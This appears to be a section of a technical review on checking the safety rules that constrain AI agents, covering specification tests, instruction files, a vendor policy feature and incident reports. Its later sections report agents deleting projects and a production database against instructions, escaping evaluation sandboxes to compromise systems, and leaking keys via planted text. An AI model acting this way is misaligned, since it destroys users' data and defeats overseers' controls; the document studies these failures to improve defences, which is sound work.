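Replaying successful work through the rules detects only wrongful blocks. A rule that permits too much blocks none of this work, so it looks perfect. To detect misses, the same program would need to replay records of incidents and check whether the rules block the harmful calls. A hospital may have such records for common drug errors, but not for an accident that hasn't happened yet.

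### Good examples, bad examples and altered rules

If the records don't contain a case, somebody can invent it. Lahiri describes two automatic measures for program specifications. The first, which Lahiri calls soundness, is whether the specification accepts every correct example. The second, completeness, is the share of bad examples that it rejects, where a bad example is usually a correct one with its result changed. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) swap the two terms in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. For an agent's rules, a failure on the first measure is a wrongful block and a failure on the second is a miss.

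Lahiri gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It requires that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. An empty result satisfies both conditions even if the lists share many elements, yet expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". An automatic test revealed the problem by replacing correct results with wrong ones, some of which the specification accepted. Across the whole set of specifications, such tests found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the human labelling had missed.

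Many generated specifications seem to be too permissive. Dai and colleagues cite a study of conditions that GPT-5 wrote for Python functions. Of the conditions that raised no false alarms on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty version the researchers tried.

Suppose a policy requires approval for refunds above $50. The good examples might be a $30 refund without approval and an $80 refund with it. Removing the approval from the $80 refund gives a bad example. A rule mistakenly written with a limit of $500 would accept this bad example and so fail the test.

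A developer can also alter the rule to check whether the examples are thorough enough. If "above $50" becomes "$50 or more", the two rules differ only for a refund of exactly $50. If no example includes that amount, both rules give the same result on every example, and the developer needs to add one for $50. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) typically uses similarly small alterations. To produce bad examples, its software makes up to five altered copies of a correct program, for instance by swapping plus and minus or "and" and "or", and uses a language model to create subtler faults if these are not enough.

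Alterations can also expose an empty proof. *Containment Verification* (2026) notes that a specification can pass a verifier because it is true of every program, or because it is also true of a deliberately unsafe one. Its procedure therefore uses a language model to insert a plausible error and requires the verifier to reject the altered version. If the verifier accepts that version, the original proof did not depend on the part that contains the error.

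The method becomes less reliable when several results are acceptable. If a program may return two numbers in either order, changing `[4,5]` to `[5,4]` gives another correct result, and a test that treats this result as wrong will penalize a specification for allowing it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) calls this a false rejection. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) considers a stricter test, which passes only specifications that permit exactly one result, but decides against it because correct specifications that allow a choice would fail. The same problem arises with an agent's rules, for example when a shop lets customers take a refund on their card or on a gift card.

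Tests with altered results can also miss a lax specification if none of the alterations violates the requirement it lacks. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* describes a program that must pick the odd numbers out of a list. A specification that left out the requirement to keep the numbers in their original order passed such tests. Domain experts can help because they know which mistakes people and agents make. For example, a claims handler doesn't need to know formal logic to write down ten payments that should never go through.

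### Plain-language translations and model judges

Reviewers who can't read formal rules can have a language model translate the rules into plain language, then compare the translation with the policy. In an automatic version, a model turns that translation back into formal rules, and a solver checks whether the new rules are equivalent to the originals.

A model that explains a rule in plain language may describe what the rule was supposed to do rather than what it does. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's policy for work email, and in AgentGuardian's rule for reading files, the plain-language explanation was stricter than the rule. A conventional program with a fixed phrase for each part of the rule language would avoid this kind of error. But it would translate the predicate `is_to_family_member` as "the recipient is a family member", and the reader still wouldn't know that the function behind it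 compares only first names.

The automatic version can also miss an ambiguity. For example, a model might turn "refunds above $50 require approval" into a rule that tests each refund separately, when the shop meant the total refunded on an order. When asked to describe the rule, the model will probably produce nearly the same sentence, and then the same rule from that sentence. The solver will find the two rules equivalent, so the check won't reveal the mistake.

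Model judges compare rules or their decisions directly with the policy, and they find some errors that other checks miss. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy and 109 calls that their compiled rules would have refused, all from successful runs. The model considered 57 of these calls permitted. Whether 48 of the 57 were permitted depended on whether one "yes" covers several changes. The model was right about three of the other nine and wrong about six, in which the shop agent had not authenticated the customer.

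In all three, the customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy to a better cabin on the same flights. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy booking but permits changing the cabin. The airline has one tool for both, and the compiled rule blocked that tool for every basic economy booking, so the judge had found a real error in the rules. In a fourth such case, though, the judge also wrongly classified the upgrade as forbidden.

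The judge was right in only three of the nine disputes that the records could settle, so a developer can't accept its verdicts without checking them. It is more useful for choosing which decisions a person should review. Developers also can't rely on such a judge to catch bad rules before deployment. The procedure of Mondl and colleagues included one and still produced the rule that forbids all further tool calls after a single error.

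### Independent versions and cases that separate them

Ambiguities are easier to find when two authors separately translate the same policy into rules. If they understood the policy differently, their rules will differ in some case, and a solver can search for that case.

Take the refund policy again. One author writes a rule that tests each refund, and another writes a rule that tests the total refunded on an order. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be successive refunds on the same order:

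```
Rule A:   refund n needs approval if   rₙ > 50
Rule B:   refund n needs approval if   r₁ + r₂ + ... + rₙ > 50
```

The solver searches for amounts on which the two rules disagree. They disagree on the second refund when r₂ is at most 50 and r₁ + r₂ is more than 50. Two refunds of $30 meet both conditions. Rule A allows both, while rule B requires approval for the second. Rule A never requires approval when rule B doesn't, because a single refund above $50 also takes the total above $50. If the shop meant rule B, rule A has misses, and if it meant rule A, rule B has wrongful blocks.

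The software can now ask the shop's refund manager whether a second $30 refund on the same order needs approval. The manager doesn't have to read either formula, a task at which even trained people often fail. A few more cases can distinguish further readings, such as a limit on what one customer receives in a day:

| Case, all on one day | Rule A: each refund | Rule B: total per order | Rule C: total per customer per day |
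|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of $60 | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| $30, then $30 on the same order | No approval | Approval | Approval |
| $30, then $30 on the customer's other order | No approval | No approval | Approval |
| $80 with approval, then $5 on the same order | No approval | Approval | Approval |

The entries for the last three cases refer to the second refund. Asking about the $60 refund doesn't help choose a rule because all three give the same answer, though it is the example most people would think of first. The two cases with pairs of $30 refunds are enough to choose among the rules. The last case can show that all three are wrong. A manager who wants approval for the second $30 refund but not for the $5 one apparently wants to count only refunds that nobody has approved yet, and none of the rules does that. The software should therefore keep asking questions after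 it has narrowed the choice to one rule.

There is some evidence that people can answer such questions. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs from a request and shows the user examples where their outputs differ. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-generated code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and tested only code, so the gain for safety rules could be quite different. For a policy, even an "undefined" answer would be useful, because it would show that whoever is responsible for the policy has a decision to make.

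Misreadings that the authors share remain a problem here too. If both authors write rules that check each refund separately, nobody asks the manager about two $30 refunds. In the real case of the cabin upgrades, the rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand contained the same error as the compiled ones, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The sets were not fully independent, since both used the same predicate for basic economy bookings.

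Generating many specifications with one model and choosing the most common can still select a wrong one. Dai and colleagues asked a model 30 times to specify a small programming task, which was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Five specifications were correct, but eight shared an error that allowed −1 as an answer for any list, so the most common specification was wrong.

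One method makes the model write the specification in two small artificial languages. The software cuts specifications sampled from the model into fragments, which become the vocabulary of both languages. A solver chooses the cuts so that each sampled specification has a different structure in each language. The model then formalises the task separately in both, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Because the model can't reuse the structure of its first answer, it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

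Dai and colleagues tested this method on two sets of programming problems with GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, and compared it with voting, translation back and forth, and accepting the first answer. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best of these alternatives on one set and 42.9% higher on the other. Among accepted specifications that allowed all correct results, those from the new method also rejected more faulty programs, 98.6% compared with 92.8% on the first set and 96.2% compared with 78.3% on the second.

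The gain may be smaller for safety policies. A programming problem usually states its task fairly completely, and the difficulty is in the logic. The refund policy's logic is trivial, but the sentence doesn't mention totals, and a new notation gives a model no obvious reason to think of them. Someone who has seen customers split a large refund into small ones would think of them at once, so a second version by a domain expert is probably more useful than one by a model.

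### What each check needs from people

| Method | Errors it can detect | Errors it leaves undetected | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks | Rules that can't function | Working rules with the wrong meaning, missing rules | Preparing the predicates and tables once per domain |
| Solver search against invariants | Contradictions, rules that never apply, breaches of an invariant | Harm that no invariant covers, wrong records | Choosing the invariants |
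| Proof that code meets its conditions | Code that conflicts with the conditions | Misreadings in both the code and the conditions | Checking the conditions |
| Replay of successful runs | Rules that block ordinary work | Rules that permit too much, blocks on rare work | Examining the rules with high refusal rates |
| Good and altered examples | Wrongful blocks and misses in the cases tested | Errors in cases that nobody thought of | Writing or checking examples |
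| Translation back and model judges | Some conflicts between the rules and the policy's wording | Misreadings that the models share | Checking descriptions and verdicts |
| Comparison of independent versions | Ambiguities and mistakes that only one author made | Misreadings and omissions that all authors share | Judging a few concrete cases |

Most of these methods work equally well on hand-written rules, because they examine only the finished rules. Yu and colleagues' enforcer repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads a file of rules, whoever wrote them. The expert or engineer must use a language that the checking program can analyze, and it may not be able to analyze a predicate written as free-form Python code. Solver searches have the same requirement, while replay and examples need only a program that can run the rules.

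Comparing independently written versions of a specification requires a second author. A company that has paid an expert to write its rules will rarely pay another to write them again, but a model can draft a second version for very little money. The expert then has to judge only the cases where the two versions differ.

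## Who writes the constraints of agents in use, and how they have failed

Outside research papers, the constraints on an agent can come from its vendor, from the company that deploys it or from whoever uses it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons up to April 2026. For those that let people write rules, it recorded who writes them and what makes the agent comply:

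| Author | Usual form of the rules | What holds the agent to them |
|---|---|---|
| End users | Ordinary language | The model's tendency to follow instructions |
| Developers | Configuration files or code | A separate program |
| Security specialists and administrators | Formal rules or central settings | A separate program or the operating system |

The survey calls this a "usability cliff" because end users can't get dependable enforcement without first becoming developers. For example, a claims handler can write "never pay a claim on a lapsed policy" in a file that the model reads, but she needs an engineer to turn it into a rule that a program checks. Most people who know the task therefore can't set up the most dependable enforcement themselves.

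The survey's own data contain exceptions. It attributes four kinds of rule to end users, and a program applies two of them exactly: a list of blocked commands in Claude Code and permission settings in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. With these, a user can allow or forbid a tool or command by name, which is enough to block a particular download program but not to express a condition about lapsed policies.

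Its counts are also rough. It reports that 14 of the 21 products let people write policies, but its table lists 14 sets of rules from only 11 products, because Claude Code appears three times and Cursor, another coding agent, appears twice. The true share is probably closer to half than to two thirds.

Vendors write many of the rules that programs enforce. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six coding agents, which can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on the user's computer. OpenAI's Codex comes with 120 rules for filtering these commands, VS Code Copilot with 122 and Google's Gemini CLI with 75, while Cursor has none by default. The engineers who wrote these rules know operating systems well, but they can't know which folder on a particular user's laptop holds the only copy of an important file.

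Users also create rules when they answer permission prompts. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a single file. Codex requests permission to run a command, and the user chooses the option not to be asked again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. That choice permits many edits beyond the one the user wanted. According to the survey, such permissions accumulate, and only two products offer any way to narrow them.

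### Instruction files for coding agents

End users who write constraints in ordinary language mostly put them in instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. A developer keeps the file with the project's code, and the agent reads it at the start of each session. Nothing outside the model enforces the file, so if a planted instruction contradicts it, only the model's training determines which one the agent follows.

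In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. In the sample, 75.9% of files explain how to test the software, but only 14.8% mention security. The security category covers the security of the software itself, such as which users may access a service, so the 14.8% is weak evidence of how many files constrain agents.

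In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) studied the Cursor rule files of 401 projects. Security guidance appears in 34% of the projects but makes up only 2% of the lines. The 34% may be high partly because the study counts projects, which have nearly five rule files each on average. Instructions about the model's behaviour appear in 36% of the projects and also make up 2% of the lines. These include real constraints, such as "Do not run test-teardown even if tests are successful", but also requests to ask clarifying questions. A language model assigned the labels, and its agreement with human raters on 30 projects was substantial but far from perfect.

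Neither study counted limits on the agent's own actions separately, so the share of files that contain safety constraints is unknown, though it is probably well below half. A developer who runs the agent on a disposable copy of the project may have little need for such constraints, so their absence isn't necessarily an oversight.

Developers keep these files current. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one update. Of 100 later updates they examined by hand, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any, so the files tend to grow. One project's file includes an instruction for agents to update it whenever they learn something future tasks might need. This is convenient for build commands but would be a poor arrangement for safety constraints, because the agent could rewrite its own constraints.

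There is less evidence on whether agents obey the files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that the large studies describe the files without testing adherence. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues do report two small checks, each on a project that introduced a rule to indent code by four spaces:

| Project's agent | Lines breaking the rule before it was in the file | Lines breaking it afterwards |
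|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.8% | 11.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The rule probably helped, but two projects can't establish that it caused the change. The first agent still broke a trivial rule on one line in nine, while a formatting program would fix every line. The difference between asking an agent to follow a rule and enforcing the rule matters far more when the rule concerns deleting a database.

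### Files written by developers and by models

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources directly. It used 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file that the agent's own set-up command had generated, and with no file.

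| Comparison | Average difference in tasks solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file against no file | −2% | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against no file | +2.4% | 0.21 |
| Developers' file against generated file | In favour of the developers | 0.038 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. The advantage of the developers' files over the model's is the only result with a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is one of four comparisons in the paper and would not pass a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The size of the advantage is also unclear, because the introduction gives 7% but the two differences from having no file add up to only 4.4%. Some of the developers' files may have started as a model's draft, since Gloaguen and colleagues conclude only that people probably wrote or edited them.

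The direction of the result is still plausible, because the generator can read only the project, which the agent can also read, while a developer may know conventions that nobody has recorded. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements missing from the project's other documentation.

However, they measured completed tasks, not safety. A sentence in the file that stopped an agent from deleting customer records would improve the score only if one of the 138 tasks would otherwise have led the agent to delete them. Both kinds of file also made agents more expensive to run, because the agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploration.

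### From ordinary language to enforced rules

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells for running agents, has a feature that lets people write constraints in ordinary language and have a program enforce them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (3 March 2026) names security, compliance and operations teams as the people who would define the rules. A gateway intercepts each tool call, and a policy engine allows or denies it.

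The engine applies rules in Cedar, the access-control language that Mondl and colleagues used for their medical rules. An example in AWS's documentation lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. In simplified notation:

```
permit ( user == "refund-agent",
         action == "process_refund" )
when { amount < 500 }
```

As in Shi and colleagues' Progent, the engine denies any call that no rule permits. A rule that forbids a call overrides every rule that permits it. A $499 refund therefore goes through unless another rule forbids it, while a $500 refund needs another rule that permits it.

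To generate a rule, someone describes the requirement in English, and a language model drafts candidate policies using the gateway's list of tools and their arguments. AWS describes one check that compares the candidates with that list and another that uses automated reasoning to look for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

A draft has no effect until the customer creates a policy from it. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* advises customers to review the drafts and create the policies they want within seven days, after which the service deletes the drafts. The created policies don't expire. Customers can first run the policy engine in a mode that only logs its decisions, then switch to enforcement.

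For a compliance officer, this is an improvement over an instruction file, because she can get an enforced rule without learning Cedar. But if she meant $500 and the draft set a limit of $5,000, it would probably pass both checks, because the rule would still fit the tool and could still be satisfied. She would have to notice the error herself, and automation bias may make her more likely to accept the draft. The logs, like replays of recorded work, would mostly show actions that were wrongly blocked.

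The refund rule also checks each call separately, so two refunds of $400 both pass. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a later extension for constraints over time, including limits on cumulative effects and required sequences of calls. With this extension, a company can also limit total refunds.

These are the vendor's descriptions of its own product, and they do not measure how often the generated rules are right. They do call into question the survey's finding that no production system has a model generate policies for people to review. AgentCore's feature appears to do this, and it became generally available before the survey's cut-off.

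### When the rule was wrong and when nothing enforced it

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, and the rest demonstrated possible attacks or described weaknesses.

If the enforcer did exactly what the rules required and harm followed anyway, the specification failed. If the rules forbade the action and the agent took it regardless, enforcement failed. Zhong and colleagues don't use this distinction, but it fits most of their categories:

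| Cause | Reports | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored a written instruction, or the instruction had dropped out of its working text | 56 | Enforcement, because no program checked the instruction |
| Rules for the agent's file tools did not cover shell commands | 77 | Enforcement, because some actions bypassed the check |
| A filter judged the wording of a command and not its effect | 52 | Specification |
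| An isolated environment was too strict for the work or too loose inside its limits | 41 | Specification |
| A fixed policy did not suit the task | 130 | Specification |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 | Neither, because a person had removed the check |

One report can have several causes, so the numbers can't be added up. Filters that an agent got around are classified as rules written too narrowly, because the enforcer applied them correctly. For example, an author who meant to forbid all deletion wrote a rule that forbids only one deletion command.

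In one report of an enforcement failure, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all of the project's code. The constraint was only text for the model to interpret. An enforcer could have applied it with a log of the files the agent created and a single predicate, "the agent created this file".

In July 2025, a coding agent offered by the company Replit deleted a production database, meaning one in live use. The survey traces this to a configuration that let the agent change production data during development work. On this account, the specification was at fault, and the agent did not need to bypass its limits because whoever configured them had set them too wide.

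When a rule wrongly blocks too many actions, people sometimes turn it off and lose its protection against harmful ones. A Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Counting misses and wrongful blocks separately hides the fact that wrongful blocks can lead to misses.

Specialists make such mistakes too. Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations. The approval mechanism worked as written, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the developers mistakenly exempted one common network command, and that an attacker could use planted text to leak passwords and keys through it.

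Boundaries around tests failed in two incidents in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". The word "misconfigured" suggests a failure of specification, in which the boundary in force was not the one people had intended. In the other, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is closer to a failure of enforcement, because the intended boundary existed but did not cover every route out. Anthropic and OpenAI both employ specialists in AI security, so expertise alone evidently doesn't guarantee a correct boundary.

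### Rules that users add as the need arises

Zhong and colleagues' remedy for the file incidents is YoloFS, a system that doesn't require anyone to write a complete policy in advance. When the agent tries to open a sensitive file that no rule covers, YoloFS names the file and asks the user. The answer can become a rule that applies no matter which command the agent uses. The user gets dependable enforcement by answering a question about a file she recognises, which avoids much of the usability cliff.

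YoloFS also holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed pending, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less. The system reduces the harm from many misses, but not how often they happen. It can't reduce the harm from leaked secrets, which make up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the reports, so preventing leaks still requires a correct rule beforehand.

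### Why incidents can't rank the two sources

Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 reports and Copilot in 28, but we can't tell which is safer without knowing how much work each agent did. The reports also overrepresent visible damage, because most come from public pages where users report software problems, and users can't report a leak they never notice.

The same problem affects any comparison between hand-written and generated constraints. Of the 290 reports, 147 involve a failure of the vendors' or users' safeguards, and people presumably wrote almost all of the rules concerned. If generated rules guarded one agent for every thousand guarded by hand-written rules, and failed ten times as often, the expected number of reports about them would be only about 1.5, and the chance of no reports would be almost one in four. Zhong and colleagues' collection also ends in March 2026, the month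 AgentCore's policy feature became generally available, so it could hardly contain failures of rules that customers generated with it.
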